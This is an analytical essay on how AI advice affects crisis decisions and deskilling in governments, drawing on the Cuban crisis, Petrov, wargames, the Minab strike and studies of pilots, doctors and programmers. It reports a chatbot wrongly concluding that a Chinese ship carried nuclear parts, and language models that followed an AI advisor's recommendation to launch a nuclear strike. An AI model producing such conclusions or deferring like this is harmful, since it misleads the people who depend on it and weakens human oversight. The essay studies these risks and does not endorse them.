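If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the call to the regulator would expose half of its mistakes, and a wrongful freeze does 100 units of harm, then the call prevents 5 units of harm on average. Staff should make the call if a day's delay does 2 units of harm and skip it if the delay does 20. If the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, the call prevents just half a unit on average, so even the 2-unit delay does more harm than the call prevents. In a decision about war, the harm from a wrongful action, *L*, is enormous, which justifies long and tedious checking unless leaders believe that waiting would do nearly as much harm.

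### Thirteen days and a few minutes

On October 16, 1962, President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Many of his advisers first favoured an air strike, but after six days of secret debate he announced a naval blockade, and on October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy said in a television interview that December that if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, they probably would not have chosen as prudently. During the crisis, they didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invading army.

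In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank that ran crisis wargames with experienced national security staff, asks what this crisis would look like at machine speed. A missile warning gives some idea. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine offshore can take much less. Detection, confirmation and the briefing use up part of that time, so a leader might have ten minutes or less to decide. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) consider nuclear decisions especially vulnerable to bias, partly because of such deadlines.

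On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had a few minutes to decide whether a missile warning was real. He was the duty officer at an early-warning bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that an American attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, he knew the system was new and unproven, and ground radar had not picked anything up. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

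Petrov overrode the system, though he was not a leader and the system only raised an alarm, without recommending a response. He could decide in minutes because he had long before formed an idea of what an attack would look like. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. By his own account, his superiors reprimanded him afterward for failing to keep his log up to date. We remember him partly because he was right. In a real attack that began with a few missiles, the same reasoning would have deprived Soviet leaders of their warning.

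### Erskine and Miller on the decision to go to war

Petrov's system only watched for missiles, but governments may soon have AI that advises them on whether to fight. In *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), the introduction to a collection of 13 articles, the political theorist Toni Erskine and the security scholar Steven Miller describe two ways AI could enter that decision. In automated self-defence, a system chooses a response and carries it out alone, for instance when two navies' underwater drones meet or a cyberattack begins. In decision support, AI supplies predictions or recommendations and a person makes the final choice.

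Speed causes trouble whether AI acts on its own or only advises. An automated system can respond before any human has seen the problem, and it may not recognise the signals people use to avoid fighting. One article in the collection describes a hypothetical underwater vehicle that can't identify a warning shot. Where AI only advises, Erskine and Miller argue that faster decision cycles reduce human oversight and give the machine's calculations more weight. In the nuclear case, a few people (in the United States, the president alone) might still make the decision but end up "merely endorsing" outputs that they can neither understand nor check. Government assurances that humans will make nuclear launch decisions, including a 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, don't prevent this.

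They also doubt that a president would receive one clear AI recommendation. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, some of them notoriously bad at cooperating, and each might build its own system. A president with days to decide could learn from conflicting AI assessments, as she can when human advisers disagree, but with only ten minutes she would have no time to find out why they differ and might follow whichever came first or sounded most confident.

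AI can also shorten decision time without advising anyone. A country that is confident its submarines and mobile missiles would survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is real. Erskine and Miller note that constant surveillance with rapid analysis could make mobile missiles easier to find, and that better ocean sensors could do the same for submarines. They don't expect this to make a disarming strike feasible soon. But a leader who suspects that her forces are exposed has a reason to act on a warning before she can confirm it.

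This argument is a prediction with little direct evidence behind it. Erskine and Miller admit that their proposal about AI's growing role in these decisions "remains speculative", although elsewhere they call direct contributions by AI "imminent and inevitable". Their case for how leaders would behave relies on automation bias, which researchers have mostly measured in people who are not leaders.

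### Simulated crises

Christopher Whyte, a homeland security scholar, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals for his article *Bolts from the blue*. According to the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where he teaches, he compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision-support tool, and with AI that had authority to decide for itself. When the AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it was an aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

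Whyte (2025) also reports similar caution among American national security decision-makers, who became wary of overstepping and less willing to assert themselves in a simulated crisis involving AI. He recruited almost 700 emergency and homeland security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia for another simulation, in which a foreign government was interfering in a country's affairs. He told the VCU Wilder School that the usual remedies for bias and uncertainty may not work under such conditions.

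When an AI only advises, hesitation may be the opposite of deference, since nothing happens until somebody approves the action. But if the AI has authority to act, its decision stands while people wait for more intelligence, which might not arrive in time during a missile warning. The participants' near-normal behaviour with an AI aid could mean that they weighed its advice as they would a colleague's, or that they saw no reason to be careful with it. Whyte compared different roles for the AI, so the study doesn't establish whether participants would have caught a bad recommendation.

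A student's thesis experiment tested that question by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from a specialised AI, based on the same indicators. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly mild, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

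Among people whose AI had been reliable in the first four rounds, 31.4 percent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 percent of people without AI. Among those who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake in the earlier rounds, 9.1 percent launched. Seeing that failure seems to have made them doubt the AI, much as Petrov doubted a warning system he knew was new and unproven.

The groups were small, with percentages that match 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. If two of the eleven had held back, the difference between the first two groups would no longer be statistically significant at the usual threshold. About two thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human analyst, so a confident general might have swayed people just as easily. Still, the recommendation should have troubled even someone who believed the AI, because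 a 67 percent chance of a launch leaves a 33 percent chance of starting a nuclear war when no launch was coming.

The student also gave the task to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each in each condition. Neither launched in the final crisis without AI advice. With a recommendation from a reliable AI advisor, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are long out of date, but the result suggests a risk for a ministry that plans to save time by having one AI check another. If the second system reads the first one's conclusion before giving its own, it may only repeat it.

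People in a crisis also influence one another. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to affect groupthink as well as the speed and perceptions of officials. At the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, analysts, former military advisers and technologists played through a nuclear crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with added warnings about where bias could enter. Participants trusted AI when it confirmed their views and otherwise dismissed it. They noted that the most confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did. Every group played the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the last one. The findings are also mostly the participants' reflections.

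None of this isolates the effect of time. Everyone in the thesis experiment had the same 105 seconds, so it can't show whether the eleven would have avoided their mistake if they'd had an hour. A better experiment would give the same professionals the same faulty recommendation and vary only the deadline.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites the general prosecutor in Minab, who counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. *Pentagon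 delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives a toll of 168.

The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Commercial satellite images show that a wall separated the school from a neighbouring military compound by 2017, and that the school had a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and its officials say it does not target civilians.

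The claims about AI come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, left less time to finalise targets. The school was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven Smart System, Palantir military software that combines more than 150 sources of data. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken staff hours, and Maven did much of that work in minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, and the officials concluded that staff had relied too heavily on its AI.

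Other failures had nothing to do with AI. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. The team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one.

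Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting errors in it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't show an AI decided to attack the school. The official report might settle some of this, but in mid-October Pentagon officials were planning to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Many of the articles about over-reliance on AI draw on the same Bloomberg interviews, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

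If the officials are right, staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the target was sound, a form of automation bias. But outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA picked the wrong building, partly because its maps and databases did not show the embassy's new location. The stronger criticism of using AI in Minab is that planners used the time it saved to approve more targets instead of looking at recent photographs. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have noticed the soccer pitch.

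### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

The second case is a near miss that CNN reported, citing four unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at the American special operations command for the Pacific used a chatbot in spring 2026 to examine intelligence about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

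Commanders took it for an ordinary report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* more cautiously predicts that boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

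The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the account. CNN could not find out what the cargo actually was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. In a letter covered by FedScoop, House Democrats say the ship was misidentified, but in CNN's account the chatbot misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has described what verification, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

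As far as the commanders knew, they weren't deferring to an AI. A human colleague's report normally means that someone has read the evidence, and the standard format suggested that someone had. Checking worked in the end, but only after the military had started to act, when stopping was harder and a few more hours might have been too late. The accounts don't establish how soon the ship would have reached port, so it is unclear how much of the hurry was necessary. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so commanders may have had days to ask for the evidence behind the report.

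### When AI buys time

AI could also give leaders more time. According to Erskine and Miller's summary, Karina Vold argues in the same collection that AI could improve commanders' judgment by narrowing and ranking courses of action, helping them picture a situation and offsetting tiredness. An exhausted president in a crisis might well weigh five clear options better than a stack of cables. AI can also do much of the work before a crisis. In a quiet year, a foreign ministry could have it draft plans for a hundred possible emergencies, and officials could then spend months testing them, calling regulators and arguing over aims.

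The time a leader has to weigh advice is the deadline minus the time it takes to prepare the advice. In the bank case, that was five days minus three, or two days. If the AI writes the paper in an hour and the deadline stays at five days, the minister gains almost three days for checking. If the bank's new software cuts the deadline to one day, she has less than a day, which is less time than she had before either side used AI. With a deadline of about two days, she has the same time as before. Competition between states, which tends to bring deadlines forward, therefore matters more than how fast the AI can write.

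The same arithmetic applies to staff with many decisions to make. If a planning team has 1,000 working hours for 100 proposed targets, and each target takes four hours to prepare, the team has six hours left to check each one. If AI cuts preparation to six minutes, the time for checking rises to almost ten hours. But if commanders then ask for 1,000 targets, checking time falls to 54 minutes per target. Beyond about 160 targets, each one gets less checking than it did without AI.

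AI will therefore probably give leaders more time when something outside the contest fixes the deadline and the number of decisions stays about the same, as with treaty talks that have a set closing date, a budget or preparations for a hurricane. It will probably leave them with less time when an adversary can act sooner because it has AI too, or when superiors use the saved hours to demand more decisions, as the officials' account of the Iran campaign suggests. A missile warning falls in between. The flight time is fixed, so software that assessed the sensor data in one minute instead of four would give a president three more minutes, a large gain out of ten. Those minutes would help her only if she had some independent way to test the warning.

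The facts behind a plan made in advance can change after the planners have checked them. The Minab site was on a list of targets because someone had correctly identified it as a military compound years earlier. After the strike, Palantir enabled Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. A fast check like this is the best argument that AI can relieve time pressure as well as cause it, but the software needs access to the records where people log their doubts, and the 2019 analyst's remarks were in a separate system.

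Leaders can sometimes extend the deadline themselves. Kennedy had six days to argue in private because he kept the discovery of the missiles secret, and the blockade then gave Khrushchev time to think as well. Petrov could not have delayed his decision by another hour, but commanders who suspected a cargo ship probably could have gained that time by following it.

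## Why does a reliable advisor leave people less able to catch its errors?

Giving officials more time to check an AI's advice helps little if they can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. A reliable advisor can cause this because it gives people almost nothing to correct, while a poor one carries little risk because correcting it keeps them in practice.

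Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, analyzed this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. Most of the ironies she described also apply to a policy planning staff, the small office in a foreign ministry that looks further ahead than the country desks.

### Bainbridge's ironies in a foreign ministry

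Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job. In a planning staff, an AI advisor would take over the chronologies, the summaries of past talks and the first drafts of options papers. Planners would keep the work that is hard to specify, such as guessing what an ally's finance minister meant by changing the subject. Bainbridge points out that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. In the bank case, a planner who is handed the chronology has to notice that the payments stopped in spring, which a planner who had spent two days building it would already know.

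Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. People also usually take over from a machine when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs someone more skilled and less busy than average. Planners might have to take over in a crisis unlike any the advisor has handled well, or in the week when the supplier withdraws the model. They would then have to write an options paper without the advisor for the first time in five years, perhaps in an afternoon.

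She argues that people learn how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. Without practical exercises, they forget most of what they learn in a classroom. Taking a computer's advice doesn't replace practice either, because the operator gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Operators also keep a mental picture of what the plant is doing, built more from predictions and earlier decisions than from raw readings. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. A planner's picture takes months to build and includes which deputy minister is on the way out, what the ally asked for last winter and didn't get, and why the ministry dropped the idea of a private warning. Someone who has read only the AI's weekly summaries could look all of this up when a crisis starts, but she would be working out how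 it fits together for the first time.

People are bad at monitoring reliable machines. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Engineers respond by adding alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers tell operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit comes from studies of watching displays, so it is weak evidence about reading memos. The problem with logs applies more directly, since an official can tick a box marked "checked against original documents" every day for a year without opening one.

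The irony that Bainbridge considered more serious is that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator can, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can't follow the calculations as fast as the computer makes them, so he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If his judgment wasn't good enough to run the process, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to judge the computer's decisions.

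A person can still catch a reliable advisor's errors, because even a weaker judge adds information if she forms her view independently, but this gets harder as the advisor improves. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person is right 70 percent, about one in five of her objections exposes a real mistake. With an AI that is right 97 percent of the time, the share falls to about one in fifteen, even though her own ability hasn't changed. If her accuracy then slips to 55 percent for lack of practice, the share falls to about one in 27. An official whose last twenty objections were all wrong will probably, and understandably, stop objecting.

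Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody notices the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models often fail in ways that are hard to see. For example, a paragraph about an ally's banking law that relies on a repealed statute can read as fluently as the correct paragraphs around it.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the humans. A planning director would have a hard time persuading the finance ministry to increase the budget for training people in work that the AI already does well.

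Bainbridge supported her argument with scattered studies and did not measure how much skill anyone had lost. She also thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure, as a planning staff does on most days.

### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

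The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows which control movements to make). Yet on arrival and approach, the pilots did not perform significantly worse with both off than with more automation.

The pilots did worse at the thinking. Without the flight computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map, they had to work out where they were and what came next. All of them had trained in this, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position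 and what comes next is "flat-out intellectual work".

The experimenters also secretly disabled the warnings and then made some instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and all five left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the eleven who did check. Experienced officials' sense that a memo is off may therefore not be enough to catch its errors. A planner may feel that the AI's account of an ally's motives is odd and still not know which document to open or whom to phone.

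About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer flies, and lose them if they don't. With 16 pilots and no record of how well each had navigated years earlier, the study can't rule out that weaker navigators find less to think about. The missing earlier scores are its main limitation, because the results show which skills were poor but not how much automation had eroded them. A 1971 study supports the erosion account, finding that after four months without flying, pilots' hand-eye skills had held up but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation had deteriorated.

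A planning staff has no equivalent of hand-flying. Nearly everything it does is the kind of work that the pilots did badly.

### Doctors in Poland and Norway

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often 19 doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, before and after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of the examination determined whether it was on. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average.

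The drop of six points is probably more than chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, that nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Five female doctors account for most of the decline. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change that could easily be chance. Unusually high rates like the women's tend to fall back anyway. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned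 against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had AI, but once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, these doctors were no better afterwards than at the start.

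The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, in which case the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error for that group also allows for a fall to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. A ministry with an AI advisor would be more like the Polish clinics, since it would be unlikely to stop using the advisor for months to test its staff.

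Neither team tested whether doctors noticed the AI's misses. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, which was no better than before they had it.

### Never learning in the first place

The pilots and the Polish doctors had mastered their jobs before they began using automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying may not hold for pilots who get less basic training. Someone who works with an AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

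The best trial of this comes from Claude's maker, Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar coding library with or without an AI assistant. Participants completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic reports that this group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without AI. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong, which is the skill a person needs most to supervise an AI that writes code.

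How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. According to InfoQ (2026), participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been a month later. The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, which is some reason to trust it.

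A supervisor could easily miss whether someone uses AI in place of practice or to practise better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of competitive programmers, argues that both kinds of user can hand in the same AI-assisted work. A contest without AI may separate them. Among newer programmers who had qualified for the ICPC, a university programming contest, those whose practice records shifted further towards signs of AI use tended to do better when they had no AI. Yao's explanation is that qualifying screens out people who let AI do their practice for them. These are statistical associations in a very select group, and a ministry that judged its junior planners by their AI-assisted papers would have no such screen.

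Some learners do benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of only six doctors, that those who learned colonoscopy with AI detection later performed better examinations than those trained conventionally. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster.

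### Why Go players got better

The strongest counter-evidence comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by 2017 several programs played better than any human. If better machines alone made people stop thinking, Go professionals would have been among the first to decline.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how many percentage points each move gave up in the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move available, and subtracted that number from 100 to score the move. Average scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

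To test whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although about 99 percent of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier, and with better moves. Before 2016, the first move to depart from known sequences scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it scored only about 0.1 points lower.

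The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. KataGo also graded the play, so players who had picked up the style of similar programs would score well. This seems a minor problem because those programs beat every human player.

Professional Go players had unusually good conditions for learning. A player can put last night's game into a program, see at once how much each move hurt her position, and explore the alternatives. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier Go study, found that observing an AI's reasoning process does seem to improve people's decisions. The player also has a strong reason to learn from the program, because she earns her living in games where she can't use it. If tournaments let players consult it during games, they would do best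 to play whatever it recommended, and we would expect them to learn much less.

### Which case does strategy resemble?

Planners have little of what helped the Go players. They get feedback slowly, can't replay a decision, and don't have to perform without help. A Go professional earns her living from her unaided skill, while a government needs its planners' unaided skill mainly as a backup. Leaving a better tool switched off during a real decision would look like negligence. In this respect planners are more like the pilots, who let the computer navigate because it navigates well, and the programmers who let the assistant write the code.

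Some of their work does resemble Go, in that small, frequent questions, such as whether an ally's parliament will pass a bill by June, get answers fairly soon. A planner could write down her own estimate, read the AI's estimate and its reasons, and later check which was closer. After a few hundred of these she might well be a better judge than any of her predecessors. Nobody seems to have tried this training with planners, and it wouldn't teach her how to weigh the missile payments against the alliance.

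Catching an advisor's mistake often takes knowledge of the case rather than special foresight. A planner might need to know that the ministry made the same threat to the same government six years ago and had to back down, or that the report behind the AI's second option is out of date. People learn such things by doing the research and sitting through the meetings, and they do less of both when a finished paper arrives in four minutes. Planners may have little forecasting skill to lose, since the experts Philip Tetlock studied barely beat chance without AI, but they can still lose this knowledge.

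Slow feedback also hides the decline. A pilot can find out in one afternoon in a simulator that she no longer knows where she is without the map, but a planner whose judgment has worsened will keep producing good papers because the AI writes them.

The decline may also come late. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Ministries that adopted AI in the past three years are in much the same position. A planning director who wrote her own papers for twenty years can still argue with the advisor, and if she is rusty, some practice would probably restore a good part of her skill. An official who joined in 2025 and has always started from the AI's draft has no such skill to restore. He may not see that an options paper is missing its best option, since he has never had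 to think of the options himself. She can point it out to him for as long as he works for her.

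## How could a government lose its strategic competence?

The planning director in that ministry can point out missing options only until she retires. After that, the ministry will need someone she trained to do it. Strategic competence is an institution's ability to use its own staff to analyse a situation, devise options and test them. No single official holds all of it, so a ministry can lose it through retirements and unfilled posts even if no official's skills get worse.

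### What a ministry knows but hasn't written down

Much of this competence is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully state. *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (Šucha, 2026) gives the examples of knowing which argument moves which minister and which line in a budget hides a real problem. Groups hold some of this knowledge jointly. In the sanctions case, arranging the quiet approach might take both a Treasury lawyer who knows that the ally's regulator acts on informal warnings and a diplomat who knows which deputy to call.

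Julia Curlee was an intelligence director at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that reconciles the departments' views before a decision reaches the president, until the Trump administration dismissed her in April 2025. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) writes that whoever handles Iran at the NSC must know how the Treasury words sanctions to survive in court, and how the CIA and the Pentagon prepare operations. She says this knowledge "exists in no manual" and takes 12 to 18 months to learn on the job. Most of these officials are on loan from other agencies for a year or two, so some leave soon after learning it. The NSC can keep the knowledge only if departing officials overlap with their successors.

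Officials pass on strategic competence by working together. For example, a junior analyst drafts an options paper and watches a senior colleague strike out the second option because an ally refused it last year. Records also help if they contain reasons. The final paper shows that the ministry froze a bank's assets, but only the minutes and discarded drafts explain why it didn't warn the ally first.

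A government also needs offices that can disagree with one another. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973 to study threats 20 to 30 years ahead, had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) credits it with concluding decades early that China meant to overturn the American-led order. Such an office looks more farsighted in hindsight than it was, since one that produces many unorthodox studies will get some of them right. But even its mistaken studies can be useful if other officials have to respond to them.

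### How the loss stays hidden

AI could erode a government's strategic competence while appearing to be a success. In the British trial of Copilot, civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. If a department can produce the same papers with fewer people, Šucha argues, its managers will look for posts to cut, starting with junior ones because AI matches their output most easily. People practise judgment in those junior posts, but the department still delivers its briefings on time without them, so nothing it measures gets worse.

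The damage could take years to appear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign ministry hires ten analysts a year. Half leave within ten years, and the rest become senior and stay for twenty more, so the ministry has 100 senior analysts. In 2026 it cuts hiring to three a year because AI now writes the first drafts. For ten years the senior ranks don't shrink, because analysts hired earlier keep moving up. From 2036, five seniors retire each year and on average one and a half replace them. By 2046 there are 65. If the ministry then notices and goes back to hiring ten a year, the new recruits won't be senior until 2056, when it will be down to 30.

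The ministry could limit this. If the three recruits got so much of their seniors' attention that none of them left, the number would level off at 60. It could also hire experienced people from universities, though they wouldn't know the ministry. But Šucha points out that nobody's job depends on doing these things. The manager who cuts the posts meets her budget target, and nobody's objectives include making sure the department could work without the system in five years.

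Šucha's account is an argument rather than a finding, and no ministry seems to have published figures showing that it cut junior analysts because of AI. He considers AI safe for high-volume work such as screening sources, but unsafe for drafting a minister's options, where no later result shows that the draft was wrong. That distinction is sensible for accuracy, but juniors learn what is in the files partly by screening them, so a ministry that followed his advice would need another way to teach them.

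Senior experts' jobs may also be at risk. *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, by fp21, a group that campaigns to reform American foreign policy institutions, warns that the career diplomats best able to check an AI may look the most expendable, because their historical knowledge seems easy for AI to copy. Political appointees' decision-making authority may protect them. fp21 asserts that this is already happening at the State Department but gives no example.

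### What happened when governments hired consultants

Governments have handed their analysis to outsiders before. In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that governments which hire consultants for core work stop learning how to do it. They then need consultants again, partly because they can no longer judge what they are buying. Theodore Agnew, a British minister, wrote in 2020 that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service by depriving its brightest people of the most challenging work. Šucha expects AI to cause the same loss of apprenticeship.

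The book relies heavily on case studies of projects that went badly, which can't show how the average contract turns out. A lack of skills may also lead to the use of consultants, rather than result from it, since a department that already lacks skills will hire more of them. The consulting industry usually argues that it supplies skills governments need for a few months and would waste money keeping on the payroll, which is plainly true for some projects.

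Better evidence comes from English hospitals. A 2019 study by Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues followed 120 hospital trusts over four years and found that higher spending on consultants was associated with lower efficiency on average. A later study by the same group found that trusts that used consultants tended to use more of them afterwards. Both results are consistent with dependence, but neither study measured how well managers could do without consultants, and struggling trusts have more reason to hire them.

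Most differences between an AI advisor and a consultant make dependence on the AI more likely. Consultants are expensive, so departments hire them for particular projects and have a reason to end the contract. An AI costs little per question and can help with every paper, including the routine ones on which junior officials train. But a government that controls its own AI system can keep everything officials put into it, whereas a consulting firm takes much of what it learns to its next client.

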